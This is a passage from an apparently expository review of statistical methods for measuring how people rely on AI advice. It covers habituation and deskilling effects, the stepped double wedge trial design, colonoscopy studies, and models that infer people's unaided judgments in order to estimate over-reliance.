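Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels Y(never, yes) and leaves the global effect, which is 9 − 3 = 6. In this example, the advice helps people most when they first see it, and a third of the benefit disappears with use. The signs can also be reversed, if people make worse decisions until they learn to use the system. Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before real use when decisions are worse at first, and refresher training or more selective advice when the benefit fades.

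A negative habituation effect can arise because people begin to accept advice without checking it, or because they tire of the system and ignore it even when it is right. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which has happened. Match rates would also help if the researcher knows which advice was correct, because people who stop checking will match wrong advice more often, and people who ignore the system will match correct advice less often.

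The skilling effect is the difference between two groups who both decide without advice. If it is negative, as here, the AI has left people worse at deciding alone than they would have been without it. This loss also makes the system look more valuable when someone tests it by switching it off. In the example, adopting the system raised accuracy by 6 points, but switching it off would lower accuracy by 10.

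### Why randomising case by case gives biased answers

Suppose people in a trial see advice on a random half of their cases, and that this produces half the habituation and half the loss of skill that full-time use would. Aided decisions are then right 77.5% of the time and unaided decisions 68%, so the measured benefit is 9.5 points. The global effect is 6 points. The trial's estimate is 1.5 points too high because participants are less habituated than full-time users would be, and another 2 points too high because their unaided decisions have become worse.

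Wang and Baiocchi work out the error for three patterns of behaviour. In the formulas, p is the share of cases with advice, A is the AI's accuracy, and s is the strength of the change in behaviour. The last column gives the error in a long trial if p is 0.5, A is 0.8 and s is 0.2.

| Pattern | How people change | Estimate minus true global effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | They match advice more often the more of it they have seen | −(1 − p)(2A − 1)s | 6 points too low |
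| Alert fatigue | They match advice less often the more wrong advice they have seen | (1 − p)(2A − 1)(1 − A)s | 1.2 points too high |
| Calibration | They learn to match correct advice more often and wrong advice less often | −(1 − p)s | 10 points too low |

A trial would understate the benefit of a system that causes automation bias. The AI in the example is right 80% of the time, so people who agree with it more often become more accurate on average. But full-time users would match wrong advice 10 percentage points more often than people in the trial do, so the trial also understates the harm from wrong advice.

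For simplicity, Wang and Baiocchi assume in all three models that the skilling effect is zero. The errors in the table therefore come only from incomplete habituation. Any change in people's unaided decisions would add to or offset these errors.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, make a related argument about judges. In their model, a judge who sees no risk score makes a default decision. When a score recommends something different, the judge follows it with a probability J, which they call responsiveness. Earlier researchers mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of each judge. Raji and Liu let it depend on the judge's earlier cases, in three versions:

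Treatment exposure: J = b + a × share of earlier cases with a score

Capacity constraint: J = b − a × share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a high-risk prediction

Low trust: J = b − a × share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a prediction that proved wrong

The exposure version is based on the idea that people prefer a consistent routine, so a judge who sees a score only occasionally may ignore it. A judge with limited capacity to act on warnings may respond to them less as they accumulate. The low-trust version applies only if the judge quickly learns whether predictions were right, which rarely happens in bail cases.

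Raji and Liu then compare two ways of giving the same number of scores to two otherwise identical judges. Either both judges see a score in half their cases, or one sees a score in every case and the other sees none. Let r be the average difference between the recommended decision and the judge's default. In the exposure version, the estimated effect on decisions is r(b + a/2) if both judges see half the scores and r(b + a) if one judge sees them all. If r is 0.2, b is 0.5 and a is 0.4, the estimates are 14 and 18 percentage points. In the capacity version, with half of all predictions high-risk, they are 8 and 6 points. Case-by-case assignment can therefore produce an estimate that is too low or too high, and a researcher who does not know why judges respond to scores cannot tell which. Real judges differ, so a study that assigns scores by judge needs many judges to avoid mistaking differences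 between them for an effect of the score.

To see how large the error could be, Raji and Liu used data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. They divided the cases among two or three simulated judges who followed the exposure model. Changing how the scores were distributed changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. These results follow from the model and don't measure how the actual judge behaved. The simulation also treated the judge's recorded decisions as the default ones, although the judge had seen a score in about half the cases. The trial's researchers tested for spillover between cases and found none that was significant, but Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected a response to average exposure.

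Raji and Liu, like Wang and Baiocchi, model changes in how people use advice but not in how they decide without it. Raji and Liu do mention that a judge might infer patterns from the scores and apply them to cases without a score. That would bring unaided decisions closer to the advice and make the advice's effect look smaller.

Few researchers check for any of these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. At least some people in every trial saw advice more than once, but researchers in only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the advice stopped. In 52 trials, researchers assigned advice decision by decision, and another 65 trials were crossovers. In both designs, some unaided decisions come from people who have already used the AI. The counts are approximate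 because Elicit, an AI tool, searched and screened the papers and made the first classifications. Wang checked the classifications by hand and changed 36 of those on repeated use.

### The stepped double wedge

The simplest way to estimate the global effect is to give each person advice on all their cases or on none. As long as people in the two groups do not influence one another, the unaided group provides a baseline unaffected by the AI. But this design cannot separate immediate effects from habituation, or show how people who have used the system would decide without it.

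Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double" wedge design that can do both. In a standard stepped wedge trial, a design familiar in medicine, participants begin without the treatment and start it at different, randomly assigned times. The double wedge adds participants who begin with the treatment and stop at different times, along with some who always have it and some who never do. At each point after the first, the trial has people in all four rows of the earlier table: those who have never had advice, those getting it for the first time, those who have always had it, and those who have just lost it. Researchers estimate each effect by subtracting one group's average from another's. If the system silently records its advice on unaided cases, they can also compare the groups' match rates, separately for correct and wrong advice.

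The drawback is that each group is small. Wang and Baiocchi derive the allocation that minimises the worst-case error. For 100 doctors and five periods, their formula puts about 15 doctors in the group that never has advice, 12 in the group that always has it, 42 in the groups that start partway through and 30 in the groups that stop. By the last period, only 27 of the 100 doctors contribute to the estimate of the global effect, compared with all 100 in an ordinary two-group trial.

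A biased estimate from a larger sample can therefore be closer to the truth. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the stepped double wedge needed at least 175 participants to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when behaviour changed strongly (s = 0.2), and at least 3,678 when it changed weakly (s = 0.05). The median trial in their review had 89 participants. For most researchers, the reason to use the stepped double wedge is to learn about habituation and skill, which case-by-case randomisation cannot measure without further assumptions.

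The design also requires the system to stay the same throughout, which rules out a chatbot that adapts to its user. If doctors discuss the system with colleagues, researchers may have to assign whole groups to each schedule, and would then need many departments or hospitals.

### Response types that change with use

Wang and Baiocchi sort decisions into four "concordance classes": always aligned, never aligned, yielding and contrarian. These correspond to the four response types described earlier, where "yielding" means switching to the advice and "contrarian" means switching away from it. Unlike those types, a decision's class can depend on what the person has seen before. A radiologist might at first reject the software's advice on a certain kind of scan, but accept it on the same kind of scan after a year.

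They therefore define the classes twice. The immediate class compares a newcomer's unaided decision with the same newcomer's decision on first seeing advice. The habituated class compares the newcomer's unaided decision with the decision they would make after having advice on every case so far. If no decisions are contrarian, the average effect on accuracy among yielding decisions is:

(aided accuracy − unaided accuracy) ÷ (aided match rate − unaided match rate)

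In the example of 1,000 cases, accuracy rose by 9 points and agreement with the advice by 15, so the ratio is 9/15, or 0.6. Counting the decisions gives the same ratio. People switched to the advice in 150 cases, which made 120 decisions right and 30 wrong, a net gain of 90 out of 150. Calculating the ratio for both newcomers and long-term users would show whether experience changes how often people switch to the advice or how well they choose when to switch.

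The assumption that nobody is contrarian is harder to defend over long periods. Suppose a doctor used to make the same mistake as the AI but has since learned to recognise it, perhaps from the system's correct answers on other cases. She now rejects wrong advice that she would once have matched on her own. Her decision counts as contrarian under the definition, even though she rejects the advice because her own judgement has improved.

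### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

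Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* reports that after the centres introduced AI, they used it on a random selection of patients. A case-by-case trial would therefore use the later unaided examinations as its control group. If doctors using AI had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients, the same rate as before its introduction, such a trial would still have shown a 6-point benefit from AI.

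Random use of AI makes it unlikely that doctors saved the easier patients for unaided examinations, but it does not make the periods before and after comparable. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation, other trends or a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. The size of the fall also varied greatly between centres, according to The Hospitalist. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it is almost exactly what results from treating all 1,443 examinations as independent, when only 19 doctors performed them. A lower detection rate also does not necessarily mean that doctors lost ability, because those used to the software may search less carefully without it.

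A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
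|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval is a fall of about 5 points. The trial therefore does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one, although the trial used a different measure. By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors had an average of about 17 more months of practice. The trial had no group that never used AI, so it cannot show whether these doctors would have improved more without AI.

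Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

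### Experiments on unaided performance after AI use

Randomised experiments avoid comparing different periods, but most so far have used short exercises. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), online participants solved problems either alone or with GPT-5, which could give the correct answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

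| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved without AI: earlier AI users and control group | Skipped: earlier AI users and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The differences between the groups are estimates of the skilling effect, but the first is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. When they used an unaided pretest instead, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

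In the improved fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may reflect differences between the people in these groups.

It is also unclear whether the AI eroded any skill. The control group had just solved up to 12 problems unaided, and the AI users had missed some or all of that practice. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people who had become used to instant solutions had little reason to keep trying. Liu and colleagues note that they tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use and cannot say whether the effect lasts or grows. The experiments are weak evidence about a radiologist with years of training, but they show that unaided answers can change within a single session, and many experiments on AI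 advice last one session.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 people on logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute phase in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI that was always right. Unaided performance tended to improve with practice in every group, with the number of objects placed correctly per minute rising by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap hints. The evidence that the cheap-hint group improved less than the group without AI is weak (p < 0.10, one-sided). If the difference is real, people with cheap hints learned less than they would have without them, so the skilling effect was negative even though no group's average skill declined. A researcher who used each person's performance before the AI phase as the baseline would have seen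 only improvement.

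## Inferring the unseen first answer with a statistical model

A control group shows how often people match the AI's answers when deciding alone, but only as an average over many people and cases. Researchers can use a statistical model to estimate how likely one person would have been to match the AI on a case they never decided alone. The model combines that person's unaided answers on other cases with other people's unaided answers on the same case.

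In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model to infer the unseen first answer when the advice appears together with the problem. They tested it on people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, bear and chair.

### Predicting the unaided answer

The first part is an item-response model, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Let θ be the probability that a certain person would classify a certain image correctly alone:

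log[θ ÷ (1 − θ)] = s × a − d

Here a is the person's ability, d is the image's difficulty, and s is how sharply the image separates more able people from less able ones. If s is 1 and d is 0.6, someone with an ability of 1 has a 60% chance of being right, and someone with an ability of 0 has a 35% chance. Researchers estimate all three quantities from unaided answers.

Tejeda and colleagues also assume that when people are wrong, they are equally likely to choose any of the 15 wrong labels, and that people's confidence (low, medium or high) tends to rise with θ, with random variation.

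### Explaining the aided answer

The second part of the model describes how the person responds to the advice. If their own answer would have matched the AI's, they keep it. If not, they switch to the AI's answer with probability α, which depends on their own confidence, the AI's confidence and which AI they are working with.

The person's own answer is unseen, so the formulas average over the answers they might have given. With 16 labels, the probability that the final answer matches the advice is:

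Correct advice: θ + (1 − θ)α

Wrong advice: (1 − θ)/15 + [1 − (1 − θ)/15]α

Suppose a person working alone is right with probability θ = 0.6 and, when the advice differs from their own answer, switches to it with probability α = 0.5. If the advice is correct, their final answer matches it with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. If the advice is wrong, they would have chosen the same wrong label alone with probability 0.4/15, or 2.7%, assuming their errors are spread evenly over the 15 wrong labels. Their final answer then matches the advice with probability 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.5, or 51%.

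The same numbers give the probability that a particular match was due to the advice. When the advice is correct, 80% of people match it, but only 20% of all people switched to it, so a match has a 25% chance of being due to the advice. For wrong advice the chance is 95%, because very few people would have chosen that label on their own.

Both formulas have the form a0 + (1 − a0)α. Solving for α gives (a1 − a0) ÷ (1 − a0), which is the persuasion rate, so the model still needs the one-direction assumption. It improves on a control group by letting a0 differ for every person and image and letting α vary with confidence.

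### The experiment and its validation

Tejeda and colleagues recruited 60 people online to classify 256 images each. Participants alternated between 48 images with advice and 16 without, so each gave 192 aided and 64 unaided answers. Because the order was random, some people classified a given image with advice and others classified it alone. A median of 15 people classified each image alone. The advice came from one of three versions of an image classifier, which the researchers had trained for different lengths of time. After every answer, participants saw the correct label.

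Another 75 people each classified 192 images in a two-stage design, giving a first answer before they saw the advice and a final answer afterwards.

| Classifier | Accuracy compared with people alone | Final accuracy, advice shown with the image | Final accuracy, first answer recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower | 57% | 56% |
| B | Similar | 62% | 61% |
| C | Higher | 68% | 65% |

The researchers found no evidence that accuracy differed between the two formats. People may still have relied on the advice more in one format than in the other, because extra switches to correct advice can offset extra switches to wrong advice.

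Tejeda and colleagues then applied the model to the first group and compared the switching probabilities it inferred with the switches they had observed in the second group. The patterns were similar, with people switching more often when their own confidence was low, when the AI's confidence was high, and when the AI was more accurate. They call this a key validation, though they acknowledge some numerical differences.

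This was a qualitative match between two groups of people. The researchers had no first answers from the first group, so they could not test whether the model identified the right individual decisions as reliance. The model also allowed the switching probability to move in only one direction as a person's confidence rose, so an orderly pattern across confidence levels is weaker evidence for the model.

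The comparison also depends on people behaving the same way in both formats. If recording a first answer makes people less willing to switch, as it seemed to do among Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists, an accurate model should infer more switching in the group with no recorded first answer than researchers observe in the group with one. A close match could then mean that the model's errors cancelled the effect of the format.

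A stricter test would use only two-stage data. Researchers would hide the first answers from the model, infer them from the final answers and other people's unaided work, and compare the inferences with the real first answers. Tejeda and colleagues had suitable data but did not report this test.

The way the researchers fitted the model is another reason for caution about individual inferences. According to their appendix, they first predicted each unseen answer and confidence rating, then treated the most likely value as if they had observed it. This ignores the uncertainty in the prediction. If wrong answers are spread evenly over 15 labels, the correct label is the most likely single answer whenever θ is above 1/16, so someone with a 30% chance of being right would go into the second step as having been right. If the researchers followed this description exactly, the trials with correct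 advice would have given them almost no information about switching. The averaged formulas avoid the problem, but the researchers don't explain in the appendix how those formulas relate to this step.

### Mistakes that people and the AI share

People's mistakes are rarely spread evenly over the labels, though assuming that they are is convenient. Suppose a distorted photograph of a dog looks like a bear. Without advice, people are right 60% of the time, and half of their wrong answers are "bear", so "bear" makes up 20% of all unaided answers. The classifier also chooses "bear", and everyone ignores its advice.

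Under the model, only 2.7% of people would choose "bear" without the advice. The rest of the 20% would therefore count as switching, which gives an α of (0.20 − 0.027) ÷ 0.973, or 18%, when the true figure is zero. The error inflates only the estimate of over-reliance, because the formula for correct advice does not depend on how wrong answers are distributed.

The problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no questions because they have only one wrong answer. The difficulty term then accounts for shared errors, provided that enough people have judged the same case alone. With more than two labels, researchers could use the unaided answers to estimate how often people confuse each pair of categories. Tejeda and colleagues suggest a related extension that accounts for people's general preference for some labels, but it would not capture people mistaking a particular dog for a bear because it looks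 like one.

In their data, images that were hard for people tended to be hard for the classifiers too. Before people saw any advice, the correlation between their confidence and the AI's was 0.28 for classifier A, 0.43 for B and 0.47 for C. This makes the assumption of an even spread less safe, though it does not show that people and the classifiers chose the same wrong labels.

### People who move away from the advice

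The model also assumes that nobody abandons an answer that the advice confirms. Suppose θ is 0.6, half of the participants who would be wrong without advice switch to correct advice, and 5% of all participants abandon a correct answer after seeing advice that confirms it. Aided accuracy is then 75%, and the model estimates the switching probability as 37.5% instead of 50%.

The display in this experiment gave people another way to act that the statistical model doesn't account for. It shaded each of the 16 categories by the probability the classifier gave it, so several were highlighted when the classifier was unsure. A participant could switch from their own answer to the AI's second choice. The advice would have changed the decision, but the statistical model uses only the AI's first choice and would count the new answer as the participant's own.

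### Telling good advice from bad

The most serious limitation for measuring over-reliance is that α does not depend on whether the advice is correct. People sometimes recognise bad advice for reasons that neither confidence rating captures, such as noticing that the AI has mistaken a shadow for an object.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the switch rates were 50% for correct advice and 21% for wrong advice. Fitting a single α to the totals by maximum likelihood would give about 37%, which would overstate over-reliance by 16 percentage points and understate the use of correct advice by 13. The model would also predict an aided accuracy of 74%, when people reached 79%.

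Tejeda and colleagues found an error in the same direction. When their model predicted answers they had left out of the fitting, it somewhat underestimated how much the AI improved accuracy. Other faults could have caused this, but we would expect it if people were better at spotting bad advice than the model assumes.

Letting α vary with confidence removes part of the problem. An AI is usually less confident when it is wrong, and people are usually more confident on images they find easy, so the model can still infer less switching to wrong advice than to correct advice. But in the model, a person's confidence depends on how likely they are to classify the image correctly, not on whether the answer they have in mind is right, so the model can't represent someone who senses that their answer is a bad guess.

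Berger and colleagues use separate rates in a simpler model of advice-taking. If p is the person's accuracy, q is the AI's, and their errors are independent, final accuracy is:

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − switch rate for wrong advice) + (1 − p)q × switch rate for correct advice

For the 1,000 cases, this gives 0.56 + 0.11 + 0.12, or the correct 79%. In Berger and colleagues' pooled datasets, people disagreed with correct advice in 21% of cases and with wrong advice in 13%. They adopted the correct advice 34% of the time and the wrong advice 20% of the time. A single combined rate would be about 29%, which overstates over-reliance by nearly half. Berger and colleagues calculated the rates from first answers, but researchers could also use Tejeda and colleagues' model to estimate the two rates separately, since they know which advice was correct. The estimate for wrong advice would then rest on fewer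 decisions and be more sensitive to the assumption about shared mistakes.

### A favourable task

*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) used the same images and classifiers with 132 people and reported no automation bias. It compared participants' accuracy with that of someone who always chose the AI's answer. That standard is too lenient to rule out over-reliance, because a person can follow many wrong recommendations and still be more accurate than someone who follows every recommendation.

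They suggest that people used the advice well for three reasons: everyone is an expert at recognising everyday objects, rating one's confidence encourages reflection, and feedback after each image shows when the AI can be trusted. These conditions also help the model, because confidence predicts switching better when people know how good they are at the task. But many workplaces record no confidence ratings and give no immediate feedback.

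The model also treats each person's ability as fixed throughout the experiment, although Tejeda and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer after every image and could learn from it. If people improve between the unaided answers used to estimate their ability and the aided answers that follow, the estimated effect of the AI will include some of that improvement. Alternating short blocks of unaided and aided trials reduces this error, but the unaided answers will still reflect any lasting effect of the advice.

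A more practical obstacle is that the method requires several people to judge the same case without AI advice. This is easy to arrange with photographs in a laboratory, but a hospital would need extra unaided readings for each patient. It could avoid these by predicting unaided decisions from the details of the case, as models trained on a person's past choices do.

### Inferring unaided judgments from aided decisions

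In *Mix and Match*, Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024) try to do without unaided decisions, using only the details of each case, the AI's recommendation and confidence, and the final decision. They also describe decisions as a mixture of several types rather than the result of a single process.

For each type, the model works in three steps:

1. A logistic regression on the details of the case, such as a loan applicant's income and credit score, predicts the person's own judgment and confidence.
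2. The model averages the person's confidence in the AI's answer with the AI's own confidence.
3. The person weighs the expected benefit of accepting the recommendation against that of rejecting it, and is more likely to choose the better option. The types differ in how heavily they penalise a wrong decision and how strongly they respond to the difference in benefit.

In the third step, the model always allows some chance that a person rejects advice they would have agreed with. In this respect it is more flexible than Tejeda and colleagues' model. The model assigns a type to each decision rather than permanently to each person, so someone may be one type on an easy loan application and another on a hard one.

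Lu and colleagues tested the model on three existing datasets in which lay participants received AI advice. They chose the number of types with a statistical criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. This gave two types for predicting diabetes, two for predicting income and three for assessing loans. In the diabetes data, about three quarters of decisions belonged to the type with the heavier penalty for mistakes and the greater sensitivity to differences in expected benefit.

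The model predicted 63% of final decisions correctly for loans, 77% for diabetes and 81% for income, compared with 65%, 75% and 83% for the best standard machine-learning method in each comparison. So modelling types mainly helps with interpretation and gives better probability estimates.

The more relevant test used earlier pilot studies, in which people had judged loan and diabetes cases without AI. Lu and colleagues compared their inferred judgments with predictions from a model trained directly on unaided decisions. The two were about equally accurate, but the inferred judgments were more accurate when that model had little training data.

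This is encouraging, but it does not validate the inferred reliance. People often reach the same answer as the AI, so a model that mistook the AI's influence for people's own judgment could still predict many unaided decisions correctly. The important measure is how well the model predicts unaided decisions that would differ from the advice, separately for correct and wrong advice. Lu and colleagues do not report this.

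A more basic problem is that the AI's recommendation depends on the same details as the person's judgment, so two applicants with identical profiles get identical advice. If people reject most applicants with low credit scores and the AI recommends rejecting them, people may be following the advice or may have reached the same judgment on their own. The model can separate these explanations only by assuming a particular mathematical form for the person's own judgment. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other forms are possible and that they tested only simple cases with few details. Checking the assumed form requires some decisions made without AI advice, but even a small set would help.

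### Models of chatbots and shared evidence

*When not to help* (2025) later used the same structure as θ + (1 − θ)α for a different purpose. It models a person who either adheres to the advice or ignores it and decides alone. The advice is always correct, so the model can't represent over-reliance.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used an item-response model to estimate two abilities for each of 667 people, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The two abilities were distinct. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI but not alone. Ability when working alone is therefore not enough to predict how well someone will perform with a chatbot, where they must also ask useful questions. Like average accuracy, ability with AI does not distinguish relying on the AI's correct answers from relying on its wrong ones.

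Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model how a person combines their own evidence with an AI's when the two may overlap. They express each party's evidence as log-odds, where zero means undecided and numbers further from zero mean stronger evidence. The person multiplies the AI's evidence by a weight, then adds the result to their own. When they share some evidence, a rational person adjusts the weighting to avoid counting it twice.

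Kong and colleagues analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both language models from 2024. AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave its evidence only 0.285 of the weight that a rational person would. Suppose someone has log-odds of 1 for answer A (a probability of 73%), and the AI has log-odds of 3 for answer B (95%). If they share no evidence, a rational person switches to B because 3 is greater than 1. With a weight of 0.285, the AI's evidence counts for 0.86, which is less than 1, so the person keeps A.

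Even with a single weight, this model can produce different switch rates for correct and wrong advice, because people tend to have stronger evidence against the AI's answer when that answer is wrong. It cannot represent someone who trusts the AI less on the questions the AI gets wrong, unless that lower trust comes from the person's own evidence.

One of the main quantities was people's awareness that the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. Kong and colleagues estimated it by comparing behaviour with two AIs that overlapped with human knowledge to different degrees. Only a person who allows for the overlap should give less weight to an AI that mostly repeats what they know. The overlap in this experiment was too small to estimate this awareness precisely, although the estimate of trust was much more precise.

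## Predicting unaided choices from a person's past decisions

Many workplaces hold years of decisions from before an AI system arrived. Researchers can use those records to predict what each person would have decided alone on later cases. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect decisions that a person made before the AI arrived, or on cases where it gave no advice.
2. Train a model to predict those decisions from what the person knew at the time, such as a patient's age and test results.
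3. Use the model to predict the unaided choice on each case where the person did see advice.
4. Compare the prediction with the aided decision.

A researcher might then count an aided decision as reliance whenever it matches the advice and the prediction does not. But in some of those cases, the model will have wrongly predicted what the person would have done without the advice.

### How mispredictions imitate over-reliance

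Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice on 1,000 yes-or-no cases and everyone ignores the advice. Their choices still match it in 300 cases. A model predicts each choice with 80% accuracy, whether or not the choice matches the advice.

| Predicted unaided choice | Actual choice matches the advice | Actual choice differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the advice | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Matches the advice | 240 | 140 | 380 |
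| All cases | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The model predicts that people would differ from the advice in 620 cases, but they match it in 60 of those (about 10%). That looks like an over-reliance rate of 10%, when the true rate is zero. In another 140 cases, people seem to have switched away from the advice. Comparing totals is also misleading, because the model predicts 380 matches and only 300 occur, as if the advice had made people less likely to choose what it recommended.

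The error is larger for correct advice. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone and ignore the AI. The same model predicts that they would differ from correct advice in 380 of 1,000 cases, but their actual choices match the advice in 140 of those, or 37%. They therefore seem to switch to correct advice 37% of the time and to wrong advice only 10% of the time, which looks like good judgment even though they ignored the advice. Self-contradiction creates the same illusion in a crossover study.

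### Correcting the estimate with held-out decisions

Researchers can measure this error with held-out decisions, which are unaided decisions that they kept out of the model's training. They silently record the AI's advice on those cases and select the ones where the advice is wrong and the model predicts that the person would differ from it. Let m0 be the share of these unaided decisions that match the advice anyway, and m1 the share of aided decisions with the same prediction that match it. Under the one-direction assumption:

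Switch rate = (m1 − m0) ÷ (1 − m0)

The switch rate is the persuasion rate calculated for one group of cases. If the advice has no effect, m1 and m0 are both about 10% and the switch rate is zero. Suppose that wrong advice raises matches from 300 to 450, and that people who would have differed from the advice are equally likely to switch to it whatever the model predicted.

| Predicted unaided choice | Cases | Matches without advice | Matches with advice | Corrected switch rate |
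|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the advice | 620 | 60 | 180 | 120 ÷ 560 = 21% |
| Matches the advice | 380 | 240 | 270 | 30 ÷ 140 = 21% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 300 | 450 | 150 ÷ 700 = 21% |

Without the correction, the over-reliance rate would be 180 ÷ 620, or 29%. The second row matters because the 140 people who the model wrongly predicted would match the advice could also be misled, and their switch rate may differ in real data.

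With the correction, the method again compares aided and unaided decisions, using the model to sort the cases into two groups. Even without the one-direction assumption, sorting narrows the range of possible over-reliance rates. The totals alone allow a rate between 21% and 64%, but combining the limits for the two groups lowers the maximum to 46%.

The held-out decisions must be new to the model. A model might reproduce 95% of its training decisions but predict only 80% of new ones. A researcher who measured the error on the training decisions would estimate m0 at 2% instead of 10% and subtract too little. The sample also needs to be fairly large. With 200 held-out decisions on wrong advice, the model would predict "differs" for about 124, and the 95% confidence interval for m0 would run from roughly 4% to 15%.

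Researchers can also keep the model's probabilities instead of turning each one into a yes or no. If unaided choices match the advice in 20% of the cases where the model predicts a 20% chance of a match, and likewise for other probabilities, the probabilities add up to the right number of unaided matches. Researchers can again check this on held-out decisions.

### Average, individual and updated models

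A model trained on everyone's pooled decisions predicts what an average person would do. This can be enough to estimate the average effect of advice, but not its effect on each person. For example, when working alone, one doctor might make the choice that wrong advice would recommend in 10% of cases, and another in 50%. After seeing the advice, the first makes that choice in 20% of cases and the second still in 50%. Compared with the unaided average of 30%, the first doctor seems to have resisted the advice and the second to have followed it, although only the first was influenced. The estimated average effect is still correct, because the average rose by 5 percentage points, from 30% to 35%.

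A separate model for each person avoids this error but needs many unaided decisions from everyone. The compromise is to start from the shared model and update it with each person's own record. For a simple match rate, the update could be:

Estimate = (own matches + 20 × group rate) ÷ (own decisions + 20)

If the second doctor has made ten unaided decisions on such cases and matched the advice in six, the estimate is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. With 100 matches in 200 decisions, it is 48%. The number 20 is arbitrary here, but in practice it should be smaller when people differ more from one another.

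### Decoding AI's Nudge

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) combined a model of unaided judgment shared across people with a model of how each person responds to advice. Online workers decided whether patients had diabetes based on gender, age, history of heart disease, body mass index and two measures of blood sugar. Each participant judged 30 patients. The AI was right 87% of the time. Of the 202 participants in the analysis, 53 worked without AI, 50 saw its recommendation and confidence immediately, 53 gave a first answer before seeing the recommendation, and 46 saw only which two of these details had most influenced the AI.

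The unaided part of the framework is a logistic regression:

Pr(person says diabetes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here x is the list of patient details, each scaled from 0 to 1, and w is the list of weights the person gives them. The product w·x is the sum of each detail multiplied by its weight. People weigh the details differently, so Li and colleagues estimated a distribution of weights instead of a single set. They assumed a multivariate normal distribution and fitted it to the 53 unaided participants with variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian answer that is too hard to compute exactly. To predict an unknown person's choice, they averaged the probability over the distribution and predicted "diabetes" if the average exceeded 50%.

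Advice then changes the weights:

If the AI recommends "diabetes": new weights = w + confidence × δ

If the AI recommends "no diabetes": new weights = w − confidence × δ

Li and colleagues estimated the adjustment δ separately for each participant, with one number for each detail. For example, a participant might give blood glucose a weight of 2, being female a weight of −1.6 and every other detail a weight of zero. For a woman with a scaled glucose level of 0.6, w·x is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, which gives a 40% chance that the participant says "diabetes". If the AI recommends "diabetes" with 90% confidence and δ is 0.5 for both details, each weight rises by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, to 2.45 and −1.15. The sum becomes 0.32 and the chance rises to 58%, so the predicted decision changes to "diabetes".

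All the numbers in δ must have the same sign, so a person either always moves towards the advice (positive δ) or always moves away from it (negative δ). The framework does not allow for someone who moves towards some recommendations and away from others.

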